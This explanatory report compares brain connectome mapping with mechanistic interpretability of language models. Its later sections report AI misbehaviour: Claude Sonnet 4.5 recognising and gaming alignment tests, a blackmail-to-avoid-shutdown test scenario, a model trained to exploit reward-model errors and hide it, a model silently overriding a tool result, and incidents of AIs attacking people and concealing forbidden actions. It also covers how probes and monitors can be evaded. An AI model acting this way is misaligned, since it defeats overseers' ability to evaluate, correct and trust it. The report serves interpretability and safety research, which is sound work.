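To map a connectome, researchers cut nervous tissue into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, and follow each neuron from one slice to the next. They also mark the synapses, the contacts through which one neuron signals to another. The first complete map, from 1986, covered the 302 neurons of the roundworm *C. elegans*. The biologist Gerry Rubin recalls in International Business Times Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the laboratory mapping the worm had bought a giant computer for the job by 1971. The computer was far too weak, so the team traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints, using coloured markers. Nobody has yet derived all of the worm's behaviour from the map.

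Software now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presented FlyWire, a map of the whole brain of a female fruit fly. A map of a male fly followed in September 2026. It also includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The New Indian Express reports the male fly's synapse count in *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. The MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, as described in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*.

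| Map | Year | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 1986 | 302 | About 10,000 |
| Female fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 | 54.5 million |
| Mouse, part of visual cortex | 2025 | Over 200,000 cells of all kinds | About 500 million |
| Male fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | Over 166,000 | Over 300 million |

The synapse counts aren't strictly comparable. For example, Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that the female fly's brain contains about 130 million synapses, but their map has only the 54.5 million that connect the mapped neurons to each other.

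Unlike the fly maps, the mouse project includes a record of activity in the same animal's brain. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos. But they have corrected the tracing for only some of the neurons. A complete map of the human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, is still a long way off, according to *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo*.

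### Predicting activity from wiring

Two studies from 2024 tested how much a fly's wiring reveals about what its neurons do. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated about 127,400 neurons of the female fly with a simple rule. Every neuron starts at −52 millivolts. When one fires, it raises or lowers the voltage of the neurons it connects to, depending on which signalling chemical it probably releases, by an amount proportional to the number of synapses. A neuron that reaches −45 millivolts fires and returns to −52. In this model, one signal through 100 excitatory synapses raises the receiving neuron by about 4.3 millivolts, which isn't enough to make it fire, but a second signal five milliseconds later takes it past the threshold. The researchers took every number in the model from earlier work except the strength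 of a single synapse.

In a simulation of a fly's brain, researchers activated the neurons that taste sugar and checked whether a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, would fire. It fired in every simulation. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, so the result depends on the fly's actual wiring.

They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. Of the other 95 types, four also did. The model was therefore right for 95% of the types, but predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 87%, because only 14 types had any effect. Its more impressive result was finding 10 of those 14 with only one false positive. Over all their experiments, 91% of 164 predictions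 were correct, or 84% if this experiment is excluded. One correct prediction was that a certain group of taste neurons discourages feeding, although researchers had thought these neurons attract flies to food.

The errors also show some limits of modeling a brain from its wiring. A type of neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, probably by inhibiting a second neuron that would otherwise hold the response back. In the model, no neuron fires without input, so the second neuron is already silent and inhibiting it changes nothing. Another type, Usnea, seems to signal with neuropeptides, which are chemicals that can act outside synapses. The model doesn't include them.

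The second study covers the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, built an artificial network with the fly's wiring, made up of 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They couldn't get 734 of the numbers they needed from the wiring, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds or how strong its synapses are. They set these by training the network to detect motion in videos, without any recordings from flies. They trained 50 networks this way and compared the best ones with 26 earlier studies of real flies. Taken together, the networks correctly predicted whether a neuron responds more strongly to light or dark for all 32 cell types where researchers had measured this. They also identified the known motion detectors.

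Lappalainen and colleagues describe their fly model as predicting activity from connectivity, but training it on a motion task was just as necessary. Networks with the right wiring but random values for the unknown parameters predicted cells' preferences for light or dark well, but not their preferences for a direction of motion. Even the wiring and the task together didn't fully determine those preferences. In real flies, a cell type called T4c responds to upward motion. Some of the trained networks got this right, while in others T4c preferred downward motion or had no preference. The three groups had average errors of 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 on the motion task, so performance hardly distinguished them. Measuring T4c in a real fly was enough to rule out the wrong networks, which also settled what two of T4c's input cell types do.

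Other predictions from wiring have not yet been tested with such measurements. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) proposed that six cell types help the fly see shapes. Live Science reports that a member of the team that used the male fly's map to study taste calls the resulting diagram a "hypothesis-generation tool", which is a fair description of what connectomes have provided so far.

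### What a map leaves out

Microscope images show where the synapses are, but mostly not how strong they are or how the receiving neuron responds. They also miss chemicals that spread beyond synapses and change how whole groups of neurons behave. Shiu and colleagues mention experiments on the worm in which the wiring alone was a poor guide to how activity spreads between neurons. This helps explain why a complete map of the worm's 302 neurons hasn't been enough.

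A small circuit that controls part of the crab's stomach shows how much can vary when the wiring stays the same. It belongs to a cluster of 26 neurons, according to *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, and produces a steady three-phase rhythm. Pacemaker neurons fire a burst that inhibits two other kinds of neuron. These then fire one after the other as they rebound, and the cycle repeats. The timing depends on synapse strength and on each neuron's ion channels, the pores that let electric current through its membrane.

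Prinz, Bucher and Marder reported in 2004 that models of this circuit can produce similar rhythms with very different settings. In *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* (2026), a set of simulated circuits all fired in the same order with similar timing, but seven of their 15 parameters varied over more than 94% of the allowed range. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the important quantities also vary two- to sixfold among real crabs, and concludes that each animal has probably found its own solution. All the crabs cope with large changes in temperature or acidity, but extreme changes make the rhythm break down and reveal these differences.

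So the wiring and the rhythm together are not enough to determine how a particular crab's circuit works. A wiring map also leaves out the neurons' own channels, which may matter more than the synapses. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a 2025 modelling study, found that the rhythm tolerates changes to synapses better than changes to these channels.

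Researchers never have this problem with a single artificial network, because they have all its weights. The rival circuits proposed for GPT-2 small were different explanations of the same fixed weights. A closer parallel to the crab is the group of networks that learned the same addition task from different random starts and ended up with different algorithms.

### What makes an artificial network easier to study

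Chris Olah, whose work on image networks introduced much of the vocabulary of circuits, compared the two fields in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). The first four rows of the table follow his list of differences, and the last row adds another.

| | Artificial network | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Every neuron, on millions of inputs, without noise | Some of the neurons, for a limited time |
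| Connections | Every weight, exactly | Complete maps of a few small animals, with strengths mostly unknown |
| Interventions | Any neuron or weight, as often as needed | Chosen neurons, with a risk of side effects |
| Copies | Everyone can study the same network | Every animal is different, and dies |
| Learning | A known rule and saved checkpoints | A rule and changes that researchers have to infer |

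Knowing the strengths of a network's connections, called weights, makes its activity much easier to predict. Lappalainen and colleagues took artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, assumed they knew only part of each one, and filled in the rest by training. When they knew which neurons were connected but not how strongly, the correlation between predicted and true activity was only 0.38 in networks with 80% of the possible connections, and 0.85 in networks with 10%. With even a noisy estimate of the strengths, it was above 0.9 in both cases. Brains are sparsely connected, which helps neuroscientists. Most language models are not, so it helps that their weights are available.

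Researchers can build on each other's work because they can study identical copies of a trained network. Olah writes that he and his collaborators all know a particular neuron in InceptionV1 as a car detector, and that they share thousands of such "footholds". A neuroscientist who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it, and nobody else can study it.

Olah also lists an experiment that is hard to do in a brain. Researchers can start with a random image and adjust it step by step to make one neuron more active. If the result is a whole dog's head, the neuron responds to more than an ear or a patch of fur, because everything in the image is there to raise its activation. This is only roughly true, since researchers also constrain the image to look natural. Neuroscientists have tried the same with an artificial network that imitates a real neuron, but the image may contain things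 that only the imitation responds to.

Weight reuse, another advantage on Olah's list, helps less with language models. InceptionV1 uses the same weights at every place in an image, so its early layers have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with 150 million neurons in the first visual area of the human brain. A person can study 1,000 neurons one at a time. A transformer also reuses its weights at every position in the text, but it has far more of them. The MLP layers of Qwen3-32B contain about 1.6 million neurons, nearly 12 times as many as the female fly's brain, and the model has almost 600 times as many weights as the fly's map has synapses. A weight and a synapse are not equivalent, but reading all of Qwen3-32B is still a much larger task.

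### What makes a brain easier to study

Anatomy already gives neuroscientists a way to group neurons. FlyWire sorts the fly's neurons into more than 8,400 types, and neurons of the same type can usually share a description. Sharing descriptions and using the known wiring let Lappalainen and colleagues reduce the unknown numbers in their model from well over a million to 734. When they distinguished only excitatory, inhibitory and mixed neurons, the model predicted about as poorly as networks with random values. A transformer's MLP neurons all use the same formula and have no visible types, so researchers have to discover any grouping from the weights or activations.

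Brains also have regions with partly different functions. The post *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* suggests that this is because widespread activity uses energy, so there is pressure to keep each computation in one place. It proposes that artificial networks might be easier to interpret if their parts could specialise in the same way. Training a network to use few weights or few active neurons is a similar idea.

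Evolution provides clues about what a brain circuit is for. Shiu and colleagues knew why a fly would need a path from its sugar-tasting neurons to its feeding muscles, so they could start from those neurons and look for one. Researchers know a language model's training objective exactly, but they can infer little from "predict the next word" about which smaller problems the model has to solve on the way.

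The solutions can also be strange to us. No person adds two numbers by rotating them around five circles, and someone without a background in trigonometry would struggle to think of looking for such a method. But some parts of artificial networks are more familiar. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, Olah says that some low-level visual features match results from neuroscience, and that his team found artificial neurons of a kind previously seen only in humans, which respond to the same concept in different forms, such as pictures and text. These examples come from vision, so they may not apply to how a model reasons about text.

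The formula for an artificial neuron fits on a single line, whereas a biological neuron is a complicated cell whose exact behaviour nobody can write down. But we can't tell from the formula what an artificial neuron contributes to the network, and researchers still dispute whether neurons are the right units for describing a language model.

A map of one fly's brain is also useful for studying another's. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared FlyWire with an earlier map of part of another fly's brain and found that the number of neurons of each type and the strong connections largely agreed. Companies replace their language models every few months, and nobody knows how much of a detailed account of one model would apply to its successor.

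### Recording what learning changes

Learning is perhaps where artificial networks are most clearly easier to study than brains. A training program can record every change to every weight, and researchers can rerun training from a checkpoint with different data. These records are hard to interpret, as attempts to read single updates show, but they leave no doubt about what changed.

Electron microscopy requires dead tissue, so nobody can map a whole brain, teach the animal something, and map it again. Researchers could compare a trained animal with an untrained one, but their brains would have differed even without the training. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* found that connection strength, measured by counting synapses, varies surprisingly widely from fly to fly and even within one fly. The differences between flies are greatest in the mushroom body, which a fly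 needs for learning about smells. Its most common type of neuron was almost twice as numerous in FlyWire as in the earlier partial map.

Physiologists can follow single synapses in living tissue. Archila and Prinz (2012), in *Investigating synaptic plasticity in the crab Cancer borealis pyloric circuit*, measured one in the crab's stomach circuit before, during and after a strong disturbance of the circuit's rhythm, to see whether the synapse would adjust to compensate. This is direct evidence about a change in synaptic strength, but it covers only one connection in a very small circuit and doesn't involve reward.

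When an animal learns from rewards, neuroscientists mostly infer what changed in its brain from its behaviour and the activity of its neurons. A leading theory is that dopamine released after an unexpectedly good outcome strengthens synapses that were recently active. This resembles the way reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if its reward was above average. But even if the theory is right, nobody can list the synapses that changed when a rat learned to press a lever, let alone say how much each one changed.

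New methods may make brains easier to read. *O cérebro de uma mosca foi mapeado por completo* reports that researchers have combined a map of part of an elephantfish's hindbrain with recordings of activity to study learning. Technology Networks' *RNA Barcoding Technique Maps Brain Circuits* describes a cheaper way to map connections. The method attaches a molecular label to each neuron and detects which labels meet at a synapse. Its developers mapped more than 1,000 neurons in a mouse. If the method becomes cheap enough to use on many animals, researchers could average out individual differences and look for the changes that learning causes.

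### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) wanted to know what neuroscientists would learn from perfect data. They studied the MOS 6502, a processor used in early Apple, Commodore and Atari machines. Another team had removed its casing, photographed the chip, and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) accurately enough for a simulation to run old video games. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as an animal's behaviours, and recorded the activity of every transistor.

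They first imitated lesion studies, in which researchers damage part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. They forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the game still started and drew its first picture.

| Effect of the damage | Transistors |
|---|---|
| None of the games affected | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

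The chip's transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, that any program can use. None of them is specific to *Donkey Kong*, so it would be misleading to call any of the 186 "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

Next they looked for tuning, as neuroscientists do when they look for neurons that respond to a particular feature, such as edges of a certain orientation. They plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. They found a few that were strongly tuned to a particular brightness, but they knew from the design that the ones they examined had no direct role in setting it. The tuning probably reflected different stages of the game.

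More advanced methods also found patterns without explaining the chip. Activity averaged over regions showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical method for inferring which regions influence which others got several links right but missed an obvious one. Another method summarised all the activity as six patterns over time. One pattern followed the chip's clock, and another followed the signal for reading or writing memory. Both signals are real and important, but knowing that they exist doesn't explain how the chip computes. Even the complete wiring was misleading in one respect, because an algorithm that sorted the transistors by their connections found several types, although the chip has only one physical type.

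Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a brain is not a processor, but most of the differences they list should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small, deterministic and open to any experiment. They also mention that artificial networks, which are also human-made, were still largely opaque in 2017, and suggest that brains may be hard to understand if they learn in a similar way.

### Three levels of explanation

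The paper uses three levels of explanation from the neuroscientist David Marr to describe what the methods missed. The computational level states the problem that a system solves, the algorithmic level describes the steps by which it solves it, and the implementation level shows how physical parts carry out those steps. For a circuit that adds two binary digits, they are:

- Computation: find the sum, which is 0, 1 or 2.
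- Algorithm: write down 1 if exactly one digit is 1, and carry 1 if both are.
- Implementation: particular transistors, connected so that the right wires switch on.

Suppose one of these transistors carries the 1 when the chip adds numbers, and *Donkey Kong* is the only one of the three games that needs a carry before it draws its first picture. Damaging the transistor would then stop only *Donkey Kong*. The experiment would correctly link a part at the lowest level to a behaviour of the whole machine, but it would skip the levels in between, where the explanation is. Knowing that the transistor carries the 1 would help predict what the same damage would do to a fourth game, but calling it a "*Donkey Kong* transistor" would not.

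Marr's levels also help classify the five levels of reading from the start of this report. An algorithm and its implementation in the weights correspond to Marr's lower two levels. A list of important parts, or a diagram of which parts influence which, doesn't by itself reach any of Marr's levels, because it includes neither the problem the network solves nor the steps it takes to solve it.

### Would today's circuit methods do better?

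The criticism of the lesion study also applies to searching a language model for the parts that matter for one task. Much like the *Donkey Kong* transistors, the nodes that Drori's search found for a nonsense rule have other functions.

Probes and feature labels can mislead in the same way as tuning curves, as one of Anthropic's two features for the colour green showed. Like the summary patterns that matched the chip's clock, the features found by sparse autoencoders can look meaningful without being the units that the system computes with.

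Patching with paired prompts is better because it isolates one computation. Jonas and Kording write that their lesions would have meant much more if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip was running. Researchers can come close to that control by using two prompts that differ only in a name. On the chip, they could run two short programs that add different numbers and copy one transistor's state from one run to the other. If the answer changed, the transistor would probably carry part of a number. But someone would first have to guess that the chip adds numbers, and Jonas and Kording say they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. Methods that start without a task, such as searching for groups of neurons that matter together, depend less on good guesses.

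The chip also differs from a neural network in a way that makes the study less damning than it looks. The games are programs in memory, so damaging the processor could never reveal how *Donkey Kong* works. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to the program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. Ablating a trained part of a network therefore damages the program itself. The comparison isn't perfect, since a prompt can also contain instructions for the model to follow, which makes it a bit like a program too.

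Jonas and Kording recommend testing methods on systems that people already understand. Interpretability researchers now often do this, using transformers compiled from short programs, artificial data with known features, and models with planted goals. The results have been discouraging, especially for sparse autoencoders, but researchers can at least use such tests to find out which methods fail.

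The paper also mentions two practical tests of understanding, repairing a broken system and replacing one of its parts with a synthetic copy. The hand-made curve detectors in InceptionV1 come close to passing the second, and strengthening the path-extending weights in the Sokoban network was something like a repair. Researchers have explained the networks that add on circles at all three of Marr's levels. The best-explained circuit in a commercial language model is the one for line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where researchers know the problem, the algorithm and part of the implementation. Descriptions of most other language model circuits are still closer to the table of damaged transistors than to an explanation of the adder.

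## How much detail do coarser methods give, and is it enough?

Methods that don't trace circuits can already reveal some misbehaviour in large commercial models. They work best when researchers know what to look for or can check the result in another way. But when they find no misbehaviour, that is weak evidence that there is none, which is one reason some researchers still want to understand networks completely.

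### Probes

The simplest linear probe compares two averages. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with average activations of (3, 1) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference between the averages, (2, 0), gives the probe's weights, and a constant of −4 puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. A new request with activations (2.6, 5) scores 2 × 2.6 + 0 × 5 − 4 = 1.2, which is above zero, so the probe classifies it as harmful.

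This takes so little computation that a company could run probes on every token a model processes. Probes are also hard to beat at detecting a known pattern. Google DeepMind found that a linear probe recognised disguised harmful requests better than sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* likewise reports that feature maps generally did no better than simpler methods at tasks such as detecting lies.

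A probe shows that information is available at one place in the network, but not that the network uses it. It can also learn an irrelevant difference between its labelled examples, such as length. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind describes a similar risk in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

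### Steering vectors and the Sonnet 4.5 case

The direction that a probe reads can also serve as a steering vector. Researchers add a multiple of it to the activations, or subtract one, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. This tests whether the direction affects behaviour, which a probe alone can't do.

The best-known safety application involved Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. According to Google DeepMind, this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. The most effective vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

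The tests behind the 8% put the model in unusual situations, and the subtraction only partly solved the problem of awareness, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. A large enough push in any direction can also disrupt a network. In the Sokoban experiments, even random vectors sometimes had the intended effect. Google DeepMind therefore considers it a core difficulty of such work to show that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness and not from side effects.

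The experiment shows that the 0% score was misleading, which Anthropic needed to know before releasing the model. It doesn't explain how the model recognises a test, even if the 8% comes entirely from reduced awareness.

### The J-lens

Probes and steering vectors require someone to choose a concept first. The J-lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, instead lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say. It uses Jacobians, which here are tables of how quickly each number near the model's output would change as each number in an intermediate activation changed. The method averages these tables over many positions in many texts, then uses the average to convert a new activation into scores for words.

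A few bad positions can distort an average. Suppose one entry in the table is 2, 3 and 1 at three positions, but −10 at a fourth because of noise. The average is −1, so the lens would count this part of the activation against a word that it actually promotes. Without the fourth position, the average would be 2.

In October 2026, Anthropic described a refinement, the J++ lens, which groups similar activations at each layer and computes a separate Jacobian for each group. It then combines these Jacobians using learned weights, mostly by discarding the groups that give poor results. It also changes how the Jacobians are calculated and filters out spurious words. The result is still a single linear map for each layer, so it takes no more compute to use. In Anthropic's tests, it revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, but the company presents the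 work as preliminary.

The words that the J-lens finds affect what Claude does. According to Anthropic, once "France" is present in this form, for example, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When researchers prevented Claude from using such representations, it still conversed normally but lost what Anthropic calls its higher-order cognitive functions.

Claude can speak fluently, use correct grammar and recall simple facts without the representations that the J-lens picks up, and these tasks make up most of what a language model does. The J-lens may therefore be a good way to follow deliberate reasoning but a poor way to find habits that the model carries out without such reasoning.

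### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it on activations from texts where they know the answer. When Anthropic presented the method in December 2025, it tested whether oracles could also handle tasks very unlike their training, such as uncovering misalignment introduced by fine-tuning.

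Oracles are convenient, but the wording of a question can suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes several oracles trained on Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model than the one behind most of Anthropic's published attribution graphs. Simply rewording a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. The oracles also gave confident, made-up answers. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers trained them on only one narrow set of questions, so better oracles are probably possible.

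### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without being asked a question. It consists of two further copies of the model under study, which researchers train together:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation h and writes a text z of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, receives the text and tries to produce h again.
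3. Training adjusts both to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary supervised training, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning, with smaller errors earning higher rewards.

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, an NLA isn't limited to a fixed dictionary of features and can use any words it likes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score a reconstruction by the share of the variation in activations it accounts for. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

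Reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the text is true or even readable. In early experiments, some NLAs began producing garbled text while their reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries of the text before each activation, then penalised the verbaliser for straying too far from its starting style. They also checked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

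But the explanations often contain false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks only cover claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. The claims that matter for safety are about what the model is thinking, and they may be wrong just as often.

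Editing an explanation gives some evidence about those. The researchers repeated the rhyming experiment on Opus 4.6, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the NLA's explanation, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they used the difference between the two results as a steering vector, the model dropped the rabbit rhyme about half the time, usually for "mouse" or "house". A second experiment is more convincing, because that vector might simply promote the word "mouse". In the second experiment, the system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, and the model gave even numbers although the user asked for odd ones. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanations and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The explanation must have captured something about how the model represented its situation, because the edit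 mentioned no particular answer.

NLAs have also helped find the causes of real problems. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched, which led the researchers to suspect faulty training data. They then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. Since the data confirmed their suspicion, it didn't matter much whether every sentence of the explanations was true.

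### Suspicions that a model doesn't mention

Anthropic also uses NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that a model doesn't put into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in a test of whether Claude does damage while writing code, the explanations showed signs of awareness 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and under 1% in real conversations.

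These percentages depend on an arbitrary rule. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted it as "aware" if the explanation of at least one mentioned a test. Under this rule, a false alarm on one token in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts. The low figure for real conversations suggests that false alarms are rarer than that, at least on ordinary text. But the explanations sometimes name SWE-bench, and a model could recognise the format of a problem without concluding that someone is testing it.

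The comparisons are more informative than the percentages. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measure, and steering the model away from it lowered the measure. Across eleven evaluations, making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure in some and raised it in none. These results are good evidence that the measure tracks something like suspicion, but they don't show how strongly the model suspects a test, or in what share of cases.

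The NLA also missed suspicions that the model stated openly. In a test where Claude can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, Claude stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. Part of the reason is that 50 tokens are a small sample of a long answer, but even the explanations for tokens next to the open statement often showed no sign of suspicion. The researchers haven't explained this.

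### Finding a hidden motive

The most demanding test so far uses the auditing game, with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic trained to exploit errors in reward models and to hide that it does so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on ordinary text, without the documents that had instilled this motive. However, the NLA started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it could draw on what that model had learned.

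Agents with an NLA but no access to the training data discovered the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts. Anthropic confirms these figures and puts the success rate without an NLA at under 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed unnecessary chocolate, and found an explanation that linked the chocolate to known errors of reward models.

This is an advance, because a natural motive might not come from any particular documents that an auditor could find. The success rate is still low, and the researchers had the advantage of training the NLA on a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model errors. When they used a later layer, the explanations mentioned individual quirks but not the motive behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The NLA also didn't help when agents could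 search the original pretraining documents, because a search for "reward model" often led directly to the answer.

NLAs also need a lot of compute. Training one requires reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and the verbaliser generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. Anthropic therefore considers them impractical for reading every token of a long transcript or for monitoring a model throughout training.

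### From probes to complete accounts

The table compares these methods with the more detailed ones, using five levels: location, causal diagram, algorithm, implementation and proof. "None" means a method shows what information is present but not which parts matter for a behaviour. Companies don't publish the size of their models, so the models named are large examples but aren't confirmed to be the largest.

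| Method | Unit read | Question answered | Level reached | Large model tried | Main known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations at one place | Is this property present? | None | GPT-OSS-20B | The model may not use the information |
| Steering vector | One direction | Does this direction change behaviour? | Location | Claude Opus 4.6 | Side effects of the push |
| J-lens | One activation | Which words does it dispose the model to say? | Location | Claude | Misses most routine processing |
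| Activation oracle | Activations | Any question in plain words | None | Claude Opus 4.6 | The question can suggest the answer |
| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | What does this activation represent? | None; location with edits | Claude Opus 4.6 | Invented details |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations at one place | Which learned features are active? | Location, with interventions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Features may not be the model's own units |
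| Model diffing | Two versions of a model | What did further training change? | Location | GPT-4o | Best results come from narrow training |
| Neuron descriptions | Neurons or neuron poles | What activates this neuron, and what does it promote? | Location; causal diagram for some groups | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Don't explain what combinations do |
| Circuit search | Heads, layers and their connections | Which parts reproduce this behaviour? | Location or causal diagram | Llama 3.1 8B | Different circuits pass the same test |
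| Attribution graph | Features active on one prompt | What led to this answer? | Causal diagram, sometimes algorithm | Claude Opus 4.6 | Large gaps; one prompt at a time |
| Parameter decomposition | Parts of the weights | Which simple parts make up this network? | Implementation, for some mechanisms | 67 million parameters | "Unimportant" parts matter in combination |
| Weight-sparse training | Single weights and neurons | How does this model do the task? | Implementation | Tens of millions of non-zero weights | An ordinary model may work differently |
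| Complete account with a proof | All the weights | What must the network do on every input? | Proof | One-layer transformers | Guarantees weaken as networks grow |

The methods that reach the lower levels of detail have worked only on small models. The main exception is attribution graphs, which give a causal diagram even for Opus 4.6, though an incomplete one. They also combine well with coarser methods. In one test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, and an attribution graph confirmed that features for numbers ending in 91 outweighed those for the tool's result. The NLA made it easy to form a hypothesis, which the researchers could test better with the graph.

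### The case for useful partial methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the goal of complete reverse-engineering during 2025. The team reasons that its priority is making sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, turns out well, and that its work should produce useful results within about ten years, preferably sooner. It adds that research moves faster with regular feedback from tasks that have a clear measure of success.

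By that standard, the team found progress toward complete understanding disappointing. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still leave large errors, backup components hide the effects of ablation, and nobody knows how to make readable models efficient enough for frontier use. Models also increasingly rely on long chains of reasoning and repeated tool use, which no single-prompt graph covers. The team spent much of 2024 improving SAEs' reconstruction scores but learned little about whether SAEs were useful until it tried them on practical tasks. It now recommends trying prompting, probes and steering first, and developing more complicated methods only when those fail.

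The best reply is that practical success can be fragile. If developers keep adjusting a model until a probe stops detecting misbehaviour, they may remove the misbehaviour or only hide it from the probe. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* thinks this limits how far anyone can rely on such methods. Google DeepMind acknowledges a related danger, that researchers can optimise for a task's quirks instead of the real goal, and recommends regularly looking for ways the two could diverge. Such checks help with known weaknesses, but it is hard to test for a kind of deception nobody has thought of.

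Anthropic's team moved in the same direction for more immediate reasons. Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 says the team needs interpretability to investigate real incidents, including cases where AI systems attacked people and computers or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to that. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

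These are strong reasons to work on methods that companies can use now, but they don't show that complete understanding is impossible. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao argues that future AI systems will probably differ greatly from current ones, so we need knowledge that will still apply to them. A method that works for unknown reasons can stop working without warning. He also argues that some questions about a model, such as whether it is well-intentioned or only pretending to be, are hard to settle from the outside. He compares coarse methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a debugger.

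Gao also disputes the claim that the ambitious approach lacks feedback. Researchers can already measure how well their explanations and circuits reproduce a model's behaviour. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests they can think of, so there is plenty of room to measure progress. The zeros could also be a sign that the goal is far away. Gao's main evidence of progress is weight-sparse transformers. Goodfire's findings on single neurons have since encouraged others, though *I Can See Everything* concludes that these findings don't mean interpretability will soon be solved.

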